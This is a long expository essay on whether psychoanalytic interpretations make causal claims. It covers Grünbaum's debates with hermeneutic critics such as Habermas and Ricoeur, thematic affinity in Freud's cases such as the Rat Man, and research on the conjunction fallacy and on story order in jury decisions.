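Grünbaum's more general reply is that motives are one kind of cause. He defines a factor as causally relevant to an outcome if it makes a difference to how often the outcome occurs in some class of cases. The factor need not be physical. A wish can make a difference to whether a man answers his messages, just as an overdose can make a difference to whether he lives, and the wish is still a cause if we call it a "reason". Grünbaum thought that Toulmin had simply inferred his conclusion from everyday speech.

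Lacour objects that Grünbaum wins the argument by broadening the meaning of "cause". On an older definition, the cause of an event is the whole set of prior conditions from which it follows by law. No single motive could meet that definition, but neither could a single cigarette, germ or gene. Doctors use the looser notion, and a patient surely has it in mind when he asks what made him like this.

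A follower of Schafer could accept the looser notion, that a motive is a cause if it makes a difference, and still deny that an analyst who names a motive is claiming that it made a difference.

### Having a reason and acting on it

Suppose the man has two reasons to stop answering Tom's messages. He dreads being replaced by Tom's new climbing partner, and he owes Tom £200 that he can't repay. Either reason would make his silence intelligible, but someone who fully understood both might still not know which one he acted on. If he acted only on the debt, then the dread was real, and was a reason to keep quiet, but had nothing to do with his silence.

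In *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963), the American philosopher Donald Davidson observed that a person can have a reason to do something, and do it, yet not do it because of that reason. He argued that when someone does act because of a reason, the reason causes the action. He presented this as the best account available and challenged his opponents to find another, so his argument is not a proof.

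A reason can't explain the man's silence merely by fitting it into an intelligible pattern, because both reasons do that. An opponent of the causal view might appeal to a bigger pattern. If the man has also gone silent on friends to whom he owed nothing, the dread does look like the better explanation. But the bigger pattern is then evidence about which reason made the difference, so fit is helping us to find a cause rather than replacing one.

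Davidson's argument is harder for psychoanalysts to avoid than for most people who explain behaviour by reasons, because the patient usually arrives with his own explanation. The man may say that he is busy or that Tom has become boring, and both may be true. An analyst who brings up the baby is saying that something else also influenced the man's behaviour. If the analyst isn't saying that, it is hard to see what his remark adds to what the man already knew.

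Davidson also answered the argument from logic. As Lacour summarises it, he separated events from our descriptions of them. We can't describe someone as deliberately flipping a switch without crediting her with the intention to flip it, so the two descriptions are logically connected. But her forming the intention and her hand moving are separate events, and the first can happen without the second if somebody grabs her arm. Lacour notes that Wittgenstein himself saw no contradiction in saying that a reason may also be a cause.

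Neither Davidson nor Grünbaum thought that a causal claim about a motive needs a strict law connecting that kind of motive with that kind of action. Pointing out that no law connects new babies with abandoned friendships therefore does not defend the hermeneutic reading.

Grünbaum adds that many of the motives Freud described aren't reasons in the usual sense. When we give someone's reason, we normally say what he wanted and how he thought the action would get it for him. As a counterexample, Grünbaum borrows the philosopher Michael Moore's case of a man serving a life sentence who hurls himself at the bars of his cell, screaming. He does it because he wants to get out, but he doesn't believe it will work. Stephan Pohl, who defended a version of Habermas's approach, replied that the prisoner may have had some other aim, such as expressing his despair or breaking the prison rules. Perhaps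 he did, but someone still has to find out whether that aim moved him or he was simply in a rage, which is the same question Davidson raised.

### Measles and the bus bell

Grünbaum charges that hermeneutic writers shift from one sense of "meaning" to another. A child's spots mean measles because measles causes them, whereas three rings of a bus's bell mean the bus is full because someone rings it to tell others so. These writers first credit Freud with discovering that symptoms have a meaning, which is true in the measles sense if Freud was right. They then compare the analyst to someone reading a text, which requires a meaning more like the bell's.

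The repeated vomiting of a woman Freud described is like the spots that mean measles. If Freud was right, it was evidence of the unconscious idea behind it, but she wasn't using a code that she shared with anyone. Grünbaum finds the same double use of "mean" in German, in the song that opens with the singer not knowing what it means that he is so sad. The singer understands the word "sad" and wants to know what is making him sad.

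Interpreting a person's motives differs from reading a text, even though analysts work mostly with words. If a man in analysis says "the house was always cold after she came home", he and his analyst both already understand the sentence. The analyst wants to know why he said it today and why his voice dropped.

By Grünbaum's account, the German philosopher Achim Stephan agreed that a symptom doesn't refer to its cause as a word refers to a thing. But Stephan thought Grünbaum had left out that a symptom stands for whatever the repressed idea stands for. Lacour makes a similar point about Little Hans, a five-year-old whose fear of horses Freud traced to a fear of his father. On this view, the horse symbolises the father.

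Grünbaum replied that Stephan had confused two ways of being about something. A word is about something because people have agreed to use it that way, but a fear is about something without such an agreement. He added that some neurotic conditions, such as a diffuse depression, aren't about anything, and that for Freud the content of a symptom differs from the content of the wish behind it.

Grünbaum concedes more in this reply than he seems to have noticed. Hans's fear fits neither of his two examples. Unlike measles spots, it is about something, namely horses, and nobody invented it as a signal. Stephan was right that an account of a phobia has to mention what the phobia is about, but the hermeneutic reading is wrong that this removes the causal question. Even if the horse stands for the father, Freud still needs the fear of the father to have produced the fear of horses, and Hans had seen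 a horse fall down in the street, which might frighten even a child with a mild father.

Grünbaum is too quick to call the hermeneutic approach worthless, because we need understanding to identify the behaviour that a causal explanation is meant to explain. Before anyone can ask what makes the man drop his friends, somebody has to recognise three weeks of unanswered messages as dropping a friend, and not as a broken phone or a busy month. That takes the kind of understanding Jaspers had in mind.

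### Whether reflection dissolves a cause

Habermas accepted that repressed motives cause symptoms, so Davidson's argument doesn't count against him. But his view depends on the claim that reflection dissolves the causal connection, and Grünbaum argued that this misdescribes what happens in a cure. According to Freud's theory, a neurosis can't continue without the repression behind it, so it ends when treatment lifts the repression. The causal claim predicts this recovery, and the therapist relies on the causal connection throughout the treatment.

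Von Eckardt quotes the comparison that Grünbaum used to make this vivid. A heated metal bar gets longer according to the law

ΔL = α · ΔT · L₀

where L₀ is the bar's length at a standard temperature, ΔT is the change in temperature and α is a number that depends on the metal. For steel, α is about 0.000012 per degree Celsius, so a one-metre bar that warms by 50 degrees grows by about 0.6 millimetres. Call the extra length the symptom and cooling the therapy. Cooling gets rid of the extra length, but nobody would say that it has dissolved the law of thermal expansion.

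The comparison works against what Habermas wrote, but less well against what he may have meant. If you heat the bar again, it stretches again, but a patient who has recovered is supposed to respond differently. When another friend finds another climbing partner, the man keeps answering that friend's messages. A switch wired to a lamp is a closer parallel. If an electrician cuts the wire, pressing the switch no longer lights the lamp, and a particular causal connection has gone.

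Even so, this doesn't give Habermas a second kind of causality. Cutting the wire was an ordinary cause with an ordinary effect, and the electrician could have tested beforehand whether that wire mattered. If reflection breaks a connection in the man's mind, it has had an effect too, and someone could ask whether people who reflect in this way lose the habit more often than people who don't.

Habermas also argued that natural scientists explain things by laws that hold whatever the context, whereas the analyst's general account of childhood becomes a causal statement only when somebody tells it as the history of one person. Grünbaum, who had a background in physics, gave counterexamples in which a thing's behaviour depends on its history. The electric and magnetic fields at a distance r from a moving charge depend on what the charge was doing at an earlier time, t − r/c, where t is the present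 and c is the speed of light. Fields further away depend on earlier moments, so the fields throughout infinite space at one instant depend on the charge's entire past. Similarly, how strongly a piece of iron responds to a magnet depends on its past magnetisation, and rubber bands show a similar effect when stretched.

These examples show that the human sciences aren't the only ones that study things whose past matters. They don't fully answer Habermas, because the same law applies to every charge, with the charge's history as an input. "Losing one's mother" has a less fixed meaning. It might refer to a hospital stay in one life and a new baby in another, and the analyst decides which only when he applies the phrase to a patient. This looseness makes an interpretation harder to test, but it is a poor reason to exempt the interpretation from testing.

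Habermas also made the patient the final judge of whether an interpretation is correct, which raises a question about the patient's agreement more than about causes.

### Ricoeur's change of mind

Ricoeur gave up the sharp distinction between motives and causes in his 1977 essay "The Question of Proof in Freud's Psychoanalytic Writings", where he wrote that psychoanalysis "brings into view motives that are causes". Grünbaum welcomed the change and credited it to the influence of the Boston psychoanalyst Michael Sherwood, who had published a book on psychoanalytic explanation in 1969.

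Ricoeur's argument, as Lacour sets it out, started from repression. Some philosophers had tried to fit Freud into ordinary talk about reasons by saying that an unconscious motive is just like a conscious one, except that the person doesn't know about it. Ricoeur objected that they had skipped what Freud was trying to explain, which is how a motive becomes unconscious. If the boy's fury at the baby disappeared from his awareness but went on shaping his friendships for forty years, something kept him unaware of it, and the reasons for his fury don't tell us what that was. Ricoeur concluded that an explanation of repression can't keep motives separate from causes, because it has to treat the motive partly as a thing that is acted on.

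Ricoeur went further in *Oneself as Another* (1990), where he considered everyday exchanges such as "What made you jump?" and "A dog frightened me", in which the object of the fear is also its cause. He concluded, as Davidson had, that even a rational motive would not be a motive for an action unless it were also a cause of it.

Ricoeur and Grünbaum never really debated each other. Lacour found one remark by Ricoeur, from 1986, about Grünbaum's 1984 book. In it, Ricoeur misnames Grünbaum "Arnold" and takes the book as a sign of how badly analysts and philosophers with a positivist training misunderstand each other. Ricoeur had by then abandoned the doctrine that Grünbaum was attacking. Grünbaum knew about Ricoeur's 1977 essay and wondered in print whether Ricoeur had "decided just what he wants to maintain".

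Trotter, one of Ricoeur's recent defenders, argues that Ricoeur's change of mind leaves most of the hermeneutic conception standing, and that Grünbaum's polemics have unfairly turned later readers against him. One critic Trotter quotes, the philosopher and psychoanalyst Jonathan Lear, blames a mistaken philosophical tradition, and Ricoeur's book in particular, for persuading some analysts that reasons cannot be causes. Much of the hermeneutic conception does survive as a description of what analysts do. They still listen, interpret and help the patient put together a history, and Ricoeur came to think that they insert pieces of causal explanation wherever the history stops making sense. The exemption from causal evidence does not survive, however, because Ricoeur's original case for it depended on motives not being causes.

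Trotter also defends Ricoeur's use of "psychical reality", Freud's phrase for what is real to the patient whether or not it happened. Grünbaum had compared the analyst to an astronomer, who explains events in the sky rather than his own visual impressions of them. Trotter replies that the patient's speech is the analyst's telescope, but that the analyst uses it to study something no astronomer studies. The analyst studies what the boy made of his mother's absence, regardless of whether she left for three weeks or for an afternoon.

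That is a fair point about what the analyst should look for. It shifts the proposed cause from the mother's absence to the boy's belief that she had abandoned him, so hospital records may be irrelevant. But a belief can fail to have effects, just as an absence can. Trotter himself writes that the analyst can determine the causes of the symptoms from the patient's speech, which is a causal claim about psychical reality.

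Lacour's defence relies on Ricoeur's account of desire. A desire is partly a justification a person could offer and partly a force that pushes him, and Lacour thinks Grünbaum can see only calculation and blind urges. Ricoeur's account seems right about the man with the friends. He could offer his dread of being replaced as a justification, and it also pulls at him when he would rather answer Tom. But force is a causal notion, so the account supports Grünbaum on the main issue even if it improves on his psychology.

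Lacour suggests, more promisingly, that Ricoeur had a different idea of causation, one that concerns a single process in a single life and doesn't require a regularity across many. Grünbaum's definition depends on how often things happen in a class of cases, whereas an analyst is interpreting one patient. But a coroner also deals with one death at a time and still has to rule out other possible causes, mostly by drawing on what doctors have learned from other deaths. Similarly, an analyst who identifies the baby as the cause in one patient's life has to give reasons for ruling out the house move.

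## Why a shared theme does not show a cause

An analyst who prefers the baby to the house move as the cause will probably point out that the man lost his mother to a newcomer as a boy and now drops friends who take up with newcomers. Grünbaum calls such a likeness of content between two mental events a "thematic affinity", a term he uses in place of Jaspers's "meaning connection". Even judged by affinity, the house move is the better candidate, because a friend replaced the boy within a month of it, which is closer to what he now dreads than anything his mother did.

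From early on, Freud relied on shared themes to identify causes. In 1893 he described a woman with piercing pains between her eyebrows and traced them to a "piercing" look from her grandmother. He traced the pains in her right heel to her fear, on first going into society, of not finding herself "on a right footing". In another example, Anna O., a patient of Freud's colleague Josef Breuer, watched in silent disgust as a dog lapped water from a companion's glass, and later nearly died of thirst because she could not bear to drink.

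Some of these affinities are much stronger than others, as Grünbaum accepts. The link to the heel depends on a pun, whereas disgust at a glass of water might well put someone off water. But Grünbaum argues that even a very strong affinity can't show, on its own, that one event caused the other.

### Footprints, dreams and breathing

To test whether a factor X is causally relevant to an outcome Y, Grünbaum divides a class of cases, C, into those with X and those without it. Y must occur at different rates in the two groups:

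P(Y | X and C) ≠ P(Y | not-X and C)

The left side is the proportion of cases with X in which Y occurs, and the right side is the proportion of cases without X in which Y occurs. Neither side measures how similar X and Y are.

Grünbaum's simplest example is a tourist on an empty beach who sees a line of marks shaped like left and right shoes and infers that somebody walked there. The match in shape is striking, but the tourist also knows that walkers regularly leave such marks and wind almost never does. Grünbaum complains that a reviewer of his 1984 book mocked this as pedantry about the word "footprint". The inference needs that extra knowledge, though stating it does seem pedantic because everyone already has it. A cliff can look like an old man's profile, but nobody infers a sculptor, because weather carves rough faces often enough.

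Biologists also have to decide which similarities are evidence of close kinship. Grünbaum uses the philosopher Elliott Sober's distinction between traits that species keep from a remote ancestor and traits that arose later. People and lizards have five toes and horses have one, yet people are more closely related to horses. The remote ancestor of all three had five toes, so sharing that trait is poor evidence that people and lizards are closely related.

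Grünbaum then compares two dreams. In the first, a woman he calls Agnes visits Fallingwater, a house in Pennsylvania designed by Frank Lloyd Wright, and that night she dreams of a house just like it, down to details of the furnishings. Before the visit she had never heard of the house or dreamed of one like it. Grünbaum thinks we may infer that the visit shaped the dream. Agnes is one person who made one visit, but her thousands of earlier nights provide a comparison, and the chance that she invented those rooms by luck is tiny. So evidence from a single life can sometimes meet his condition.

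The second dream is one of his own and includes an ordinary house. He had seen houses the day before, so the themes match. But he sees houses every day, whether or not he dreams of one that night, so he concludes that seeing them made no difference to the dream. He says the same of a wife who sees her husband every day and occasionally dreams of him, even though the themes could hardly match more closely, since she dreams of the same man she sees.

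Grünbaum concludes slightly too much here. If he sees houses every day, he has no days without houses to compare, so one of the two rates doesn't exist. If he spent a month at sea and his dreams of houses stopped, the daily sight of houses would seem to have mattered all along. Similarly, in a town where everyone smoked, smoking couldn't explain why one resident got lung cancer and her neighbour didn't, but it might still have caused most of the cancers. Grünbaum can fairly conclude that the match gives him no evidence that yesterday's houses caused the dream, which is enough for his argument against Freud.

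He considers the objection that nobody could dream of a house without ever having seen one. He answers that a necessary condition may explain nothing. People have to breathe to be paranoid, because they have to be alive, but if a patient's wife asked a psychiatrist why her husband was paranoid, the psychiatrist would not reply that he breathes. All living people breathe, so breathing can't distinguish paranoid people from other living people.

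The breathing example shows why to be wary of explanations based on very common childhood experiences. Nearly every small child finds at some point that its mother has other things to do. Even if that experience were necessary for a fear of being replaced, it wouldn't explain why this man drops his friends while his sister, say, keeps hers.

### The Rat Man

Grünbaum's main example is Ernst Lanzer, whom Freud called the Rat Man in a 1909 case history. Lanzer consulted Freud in October 1907, according to Encyclopedia.com's *'Notes Upon a Case of Obsessional Neurosis' (Rat Man)*. He had suffered from obsessions since childhood, and they had become much worse in the previous four years. He had impulses to cut his own throat with a razor, and he imposed prohibitions on himself, some about trivial matters. The treatment allegedly lasted a little over eleven months and cured him completely.

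During his army service Lanzer had learned of a punishment in which rats bore their way into a criminal's anus. He became obsessed with the thought that this would happen to the woman he later married and to his father, who had been dead for years. Grünbaum sets out Freud's explanation, which runs roughly as follows:

1. At the age of three or four, Lanzer bit someone, presumably his nurse, and his father beat him for it.
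2. The beating left him with a permanent unconscious hatred of his father.
3. The hatred produced a wish that his father would suffer the rat punishment.
4. Lanzer could not accept this wish, so he repressed it, and it turned into a conscious fear that the punishment would happen.

Freud used the term "reaction-formation" for the reversal of a wish into its opposite. The childhood scene and the adult obsession share the theme of biting. The patient bit like a rat as a boy and suffered for it, and he later imagined rats biting his father.

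Grünbaum assumes for the sake of argument that the beating took place and made the boy hate his father. He then asks whether that hatred caused the obsession with rats. Evidence that beatings cause hatred doesn't answer this. One could look for such evidence by comparing boys whose fathers beat them with boys whose fathers didn't, and most people would expect a difference. But to support the claim about the obsession, one would have to find that obsessions like Lanzer's are more common among people who hate their fathers than among people who don't. Freud made no such comparison. Many men have hated their fathers without thinking about rats, and Freud links the hatred to the rats through the biting.

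Freud also described events between the beating and the obsession, but Grünbaum doesn't think they help. Filling in the middle of a story makes it easier to follow, but each new link is another causal claim that needs its own support.

Another, more ordinary explanation is that Lanzer was already prone to obsessions about terrible things happening to people he loved, and then he heard a revolting story. The story explains the rats much as the visit explains Agnes's dream. The beating at three or four might then have contributed nothing. This explanation also covers why the woman he loved was a victim too, which hatred of his father doesn't explain by itself. None of this proves that Freud was wrong, and the story doesn't explain why Lanzer was so prone to obsessions. But the match between biting and rats doesn't help us choose between the explanations.

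Grünbaum finds a related mistake in the theory of transference. Suppose the man with the friends turns cold whenever his analyst mentions a colleague. The analyst thinks he is repeating what he felt about the baby as a boy, and infers that the episode with the baby caused his trouble. In 1914 Freud called this kind of reasoning the most unshakable proof of his sexual theory of neurosis. But even if the man is repeating a childhood pattern, that doesn't show that the early episode caused his trouble. Something else may have made him a jealous child, who was then jealous of the baby and stayed jealous as an adult.

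Unlike Jaspers, Grünbaum accepts that two mental events can be linked by both theme and cause. He argues that Freud gave shared themes too much weight by inferring causes from them, whereas hermeneutic critics thought Freud gave themes too little weight.

### What a comparison could show

Suppose researchers could find out which of 1,000 adults had been beaten by their father for biting, and which later developed obsessions about animals that bite. The figures below are invented.

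| | Obsessions | No obsessions | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Childhood event | 40 | 360 | 400 | 10% |
| No childhood event | 60 | 540 | 600 | 10% |

The event makes no difference to the rate here, so it fails Grünbaum's condition. An analyst might never notice, because people without obsessions rarely come for treatment. If all 100 sufferers became patients, 40 of them would tell the analyst about a beating for biting, and each time it would match the symptom closely. The analyst would not see the 360 people who were also beaten for biting but had no obsessions.

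Equal rates don't quite rule out the possibility that the beating affected some people. It might have given some people obsessions and protected an equal number of others, so that the two effects cancelled out. To detect this, researchers would have to find a narrower group in which only one of the effects occurs. But anyone who suggests this explanation needs evidence for it, and a shared theme of biting between the beating and the rats isn't evidence.

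Suppose that 80 of the 400 people with the event had obsessions, or 20%, while the rate among the others stayed at 10%. This difference meets the condition, but the event might still not be a cause. Grünbaum himself notes that a statistical difference needn't reflect a causal one. It can come from a confounder, a third factor that affects both the supposed cause and the outcome. Anxious parents, for example, might be quicker to beat a child who bites and might also pass on a tendency to obsessions. These figures, also invented, split the same people by whether they had an anxious parent.

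| | With the event | Without the event |
|---|---|---|
| Anxious parent | 72 of 240 (30%) | 36 of 120 (30%) |
| No anxious parent | 8 of 160 (5%) | 24 of 480 (5%) |
| Everyone | 80 of 400 (20%) | 60 of 600 (10%) |

Within each kind of family, the event makes no difference. The overall rates differ only because children who had the event were more likely to have an anxious parent. Meeting Grünbaum's condition is therefore necessary but not sufficient for showing a cause, and researchers also have to look for confounders.

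Even if an event raises the rate of obsessions in a population, we may not know whether it explains a particular patient's obsession. Suppose there is no confounder and the event raises the rate from 10% to 20%. Of the 400 people who experienced it, 80 developed obsessions, and about 40 would have developed them anyway. If the event never protects anyone, about half of the 80 developed obsessions only because of it, but the table doesn't show which half. An analyst who tells one of the 80 "this is why you have your obsession" is roughly as likely to be right as wrong. Further evidence about that person could improve the odds, as the details of the house did for Agnes.

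Some critics took Grünbaum to hold that Freud's theories should be judged solely by whether patients recover. In a 1994 exchange in *The New York Review of Books*, Grünbaum denied this and named the philosopher David Sachs as one of those critics. He had asked for evidence from outside the consulting room, and had proposed a population study of Freud's claim that paranoid delusions require repressed homosexuality. He also thought existing evidence already refuted that claim, because some people with paranoia were openly homosexual. Thomas Nagel, the philosopher on the other side of the exchange, found the claim implausible too. But he didn't think this mattered much, because he saw Freud's achievement as a way of understanding particular people.

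### Reaching for a glass of water

People infer everyday motives without running trials, as when they conclude that a friend reached for a glass of water because she was thirsty. In *Epistemology and Depth Psychology* (1988), the British philosopher Jim Hopkins argued that psychoanalysis extends this practice. Arminjon (2013), in *Is Psychoanalysis a Folk Psychology?*, quotes him asking why critics require controls for psychoanalytic judgements about motives when they don't require them for common-sense ones.

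Hopkins analysed the reaching in a later essay, *Psychoanalytic and Scientific Reasoning*. The woman sees that a drink is within reach, and so believes that it is. She wants a drink, and she believes that she will get one if she moves her hand in a certain way. She therefore wants to move her hand that way, does so, and gets the drink. Let P stand for "she gets a drink", Q for "she moves her hand that way", and the arrow for "causes":

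she wants P, and believes that if Q then P → she wants Q → Q → P

Once she believes that she has had the drink, she stops wanting it. The same sentence, "she gets a drink", describes what she wants, what happens, and what she then believes. Hopkins argues that people ordinarily use such repetitions of content to keep track of causes in each other's minds. If he is right, we can find a cause by finding a match in content, and Grünbaum was wrong to treat the two so separately.

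His account of reaching is convincing, but the match in content supports it less than it seems to. When the woman picks up the glass she gets a drink, but she also cools her hand, empties the glass and stops it leaving a ring on the table. Each of these results matches a desire she might have had. We choose thirst because of other things we know. People who have gone without water drink more than people who have just had some. She has come in from a run. If the glass turned out to be empty, she would go to the tap, and after two glasses she would leave the third alone. Most of this is knowledge of what happens with thirst and without it, which is what Grünbaum's condition requires. We have already watched people drink thousands of times, so we don't need to run a trial.

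Hopkins builds some of this into his own account. He points out that we would drop the hypothesis if she poured the water on the flowers. We can also ask her whether she is thirsty, and he puts great weight on checking what people do against what they say. He thinks that free association gives psychoanalysts nearly ideal conditions for this. But he also accepts that although people generally have reliable knowledge of their own minds, there are exceptions, including the motives that psychoanalysts study. Lanzer, for example, couldn't say that he wished the rats on his father.

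Hopkins's best example from dreams also involves thirst. When Freud had eaten anchovies or other salty food, he tended to dream of drinking cool water and then wake up thirsty. The desire and the dream have the same content, which Hopkins thinks is good reason to believe that the desire caused the dream. He also cites an experiment in which people went without water for 24 hours and ate a salty meal before bed. On those nights they reported more water in their dreams, including lakes and snow, than on nights when they had drunk as they pleased. This comparison between nights with and without thirst supports Freud's explanation of his own dream. Participants who dreamed of eating and drinking also drank less the next morning and said they were less thirsty. Hopkins takes this as a sign that the dream partly satisfied the desire, though perhaps those people were less thirsty to begin with.

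Most dreams analysts interpret are less simple. Freud once dreamed that his patient Irma was physically ill because a colleague, Otto, had given her a careless injection. The day before, Otto had told him that Irma was "better, but not yet well", and Freud had taken this as a reproach. Otto had also given somebody an injection while visiting Irma's family. Hopkins lists many such matches and argues that the best explanation for them is Freud's wish for Irma's suffering to be someone else's fault. Hopkins then goes further back, to a patient who died of a drug Freud had prescribed and to a friend whose death was hastened by cocaine after Freud had recommended it to him.

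The events of the previous day probably got into the dream, for much the same reasons as in Agnes's case. It is harder to show that a wish arranged them. A man who was merely worried about blame might also dream of illness, colleagues and dirty syringes, and Freud did feel alarmed in the dream. He found the older memories by free association to each element of the dream, which is bound to turn up memories resembling it. Unlike the explanation of the thirst dream, which is supported by a comparison, the link between the two deaths and this dream is supported only by their resemblance to it.

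In the 1994 exchange, Nagel defended a position close to Hopkins's. He agreed with Grünbaum that psychoanalytic claims are causal and need empirical support, but he thought we usually find what made a difference to someone's conduct by seeing how it made sense from that person's point of view. As he put it, "Interpretation reveals causation, because that's the kind of system a human being is." He thought countless simple cases, in which we can predict and control what people do, confirm this principle, so we may also apply it to cases that will never be repeated.

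Nagel's example was an elderly man who fell asleep whenever stock market reports came on the radio. A psychiatrist suggested this probably expressed difficult feelings about the man's father. The man then remembered that his father had told him, more than fifty years earlier, to listen to such reports. He had inherited money, felt uneasy about it, and lived as a private scholar on the edge of academic life. Nagel thought the memory fitted like a piece from the same jigsaw puzzle. Grünbaum suggested that the man was bored, and that the psychiatrist's remark might have prompted the memory.

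Observing the man during other radio broadcasts could settle some of this. If he also dozed off during farming bulletins, boredom would look more likely. If he stayed awake through everything except the stock market reports, Nagel's explanation would look more plausible, though he might still find share prices uniquely dull. Nagel's principle has good support where we can vary the circumstances and watch what people do, but that support doesn't automatically extend to a case where nobody has varied them.

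Hopkins's pattern includes a belief about how to get what one wants, and the prisoner hurling himself at the bars had no such belief. Grünbaum finds it missing from another of Freud's cases, in which a young man forgot the Latin word *aliquis* while quoting Virgil. Freud traced the lapse to the man's fear that his mistress was pregnant. Grünbaum sees no sign that the man believed, even unconsciously, that forgetting a word would keep her from being pregnant. Arminjon replies that the man might have believed, more sensibly, that avoiding the thought would spare him bad feelings, while another part of him wanted to face the matter responsibly. This supplies the missing belief, but Arminjon also concedes that some special story can always be found to give reasons for a strange action, and this makes it hard to know when such a story is right.

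Grünbaum objected that only Mill's canons (John Stuart Mill's rules for finding causes by comparing cases) can justify a causal inference about motives. Michael Lacewing, a philosopher sympathetic to Hopkins, argues in *Inferring Motives in Psychology and Psychoanalysis* (2012) that Hopkins defeats this objection as Grünbaum presented it. But Lacewing thinks that research in social psychology raises a further difficulty about everyday inferences, and that Hopkins's methods can't justify the particular inferences Grünbaum was attacking. In *The Science of Psychoanalysis*, Lacewing defends the clinical method as support for the psychoanalytic model of how the mind works, but not for claims about what originally caused a patient's troubles.

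Lacewing's distinction applies to the man with the friends. His analyst may have decent grounds for saying that he goes quiet because he dreads being replaced. The man stops answering Tom when Tom finds a climbing partner, he did the same with two earlier friends, and he reliably answers friends who have nobody new. These are comparisons within one life, and the man can help to check them. The claim that he has this dread because a sibling was born forty years ago has no such support. He had one childhood, the sibling was in it from then on, and there is no version of him without a sibling to compare.

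## When a coherent story is more likely to be true

Adding the new sibling improves the story by explaining why he dreads being replaced. But the longer version can't be more probable than "He goes quiet because he dreads being replaced" alone, because it makes the same claim and adds another that could be false.

### What makes a story good

The psychologists Reid Hastie and Nancy Pennington (1996), in *The O.J. Simpson Stories*, distinguish several properties that affect whether jurors accept a story about a crime. A story is consistent if it contradicts neither itself nor the evidence that the juror believes. Its coverage, or explanatory fit, is how much of the evidence it accounts for. It is complete if it has all the parts people expect, with motives and plans joining one episode to the next. It is plausible if it matches what usually happens in the world, and unique if no rival story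 is equally coherent. Persuasiveness differs from these properties because it is their combined effect on a listener.

A true story has to be consistent, but a consistent story can still be entirely false. It counts in a story's favour if it explains evidence that other stories leave unexplained. Completeness is a much weaker sign of truth, because a true account of someone's life often has gaps where nobody saw or remembered what happened. Spence's term "narrative truth" covers fit, completeness and persuasiveness together, which makes it easy to overlook how much they differ as evidence of truth.

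### Five likely steps

The analyst's full story about the man who drops his friends includes at least these claims:

1. As a small boy, he thought his mother belonged to him alone.
2. The baby's arrival gravely disappointed him.
3. He took his mother's absence as a desertion.
4. This left him with a lasting dread of being replaced.
5. The dread now makes him drop friends who find someone new.

Suppose the first claim has a probability of 0.8, and each later claim has a probability of 0.8 if the ones before it are true. These figures are generous, especially for the fourth claim. The probability that every claim so far is true then falls from 0.8 to 0.64, 0.51, 0.41 and finally 0.33. Multiplying the probabilities doesn't assume that the claims are independent, because each later probability is conditional on the earlier claims being true. A listener who accepts each claim may feel fairly sure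 of the whole story, though the odds are about two to one against it.

A detail may make a story more probable if somebody discovered it, but not if the storyteller supplied it. For example, if the man's aunt remembers him asking when the baby would go back, her memory is evidence. But the story becomes more vivid and slightly less probable if the analyst merely supposes that he asked.

### Linda, John P. and the added motive

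Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, two psychologists, tested whether people notice this. The rule at stake is that two things can't both be true more often than one of them is:

P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described a woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She majored in philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 undergraduates whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the second, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

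Tversky and Kahneman checked whether the students had taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. They had another 119 people rate each statement separately on a nine-point scale, where that reading makes less sense, and 82% still gave the feminist bank teller the higher rating. Medical training didn't help much with a similar problem. When practising physicians ranked a patient's possible symptoms, on average 91% judged an unusual symptom together with a typical one more probable than the unusual symptom alone.

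In another of their experiments, 171 students read about John P., a mild-mannered, rather secretive importer with a conviction for smuggling who was under police investigation. They ranked several possible findings by probability. For about half the students, one finding was "Mr. P. killed one of his employees". For the others, it was that he killed an employee "to prevent him from talking to the police". The version with the motive covers fewer possibilities, since Mr. P. might also have killed for revenge or in self-defence. Yet students ranked it as more probable on average (2.90 against 3.17, where 1 is the most probable). Only 23% of the first group thought the killing more likely than Mr. P. being a drug addict, compared with 50% of the group that read the motive.

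The shift in average rank is modest. But Tversky and Kahneman found the same pattern in other problems when the added motive explained the act, seemed fairly likely, and wouldn't have occurred to people unprompted. Analysts hope to offer motives much like this. The new baby explains the man's behaviour, many people have younger siblings, and he hadn't thought of it.

Forecasters made a similar mistake about politics. At a 1982 forecasting congress, one group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations the following year. A second group estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. The average estimates were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the suspension with the invasion.

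Tversky and Kahneman remarked that an attorney who guesses at an unknown motive may strengthen a case, although "such additions can only lower probability". They also saw why someone might sensibly prefer a more detailed statement. "She is an animal lover with two beagles" is more informative than "she has a pet", and a useful hypothesis has to risk being wrong. An analyst can reasonably offer the story about the baby because it would explain a lot *if* it were true, but it would be a mistake to treat that explanatory power as extra probability.

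How often people make this error depends on how researchers ask the question. When Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% of respondents gave the second group the higher figure. The error rate fell to 25% when the question asked how many of 100 men fit each description, and to 11% when respondents first estimated how many of the 100 were over 55. In experiments reported in *On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment*, participants made fewer errors on the Linda problem when they had a small incentive, and far fewer when they could consult each other. Marshall and Meins (2026) found in *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making* that thinking aloud reduced adults' errors about people's characteristics.

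Counting cases doesn't always remove the effect. In *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021) divided 1,032 people recruited online into groups. Asked about 100 people like Linda, one group guessed on average that about 10 were bank tellers, while another guessed that about 19 were both bank tellers and feminists. The effect didn't appear with a second character, James, the rebellious son of two artists, for whom the groups guessed about 18 Republicans and 15 Republicans who were also artists. So people don't always find the more detailed description more likely, but they often do when the detail suits the person.

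### The same evidence in a different order

A storyteller can also make an account more persuasive without adding anything to it. In *Explanation-Based Decision Making*, Pennington and Hastie (1987) played 130 college students a recorded summary of a real murder trial in which the defendant claimed self-defence. The summary had 100 sentences of evidence, 50 for each side, with the prosecution's first. The students heard each side's sentences either in story order, which followed the original events, or in witness order, as the witnesses had presented them at the trial. They then chose between murder and not guilty.

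| | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| **Prosecution in story order** | 59% guilty | 78% guilty |
| **Prosecution in witness order** | 31% guilty | 63% guilty |

The proportion of students voting to convict ranged from 31% to 78%, depending on how the same 100 sentences were arranged. Some of the difference may arise because testimony is easier to understand in order. But the arrangement can't change whether the defendant had acted in self-defence. Each student listened alone to a summary, whereas a real jury spends longer on the evidence and then argues about it.

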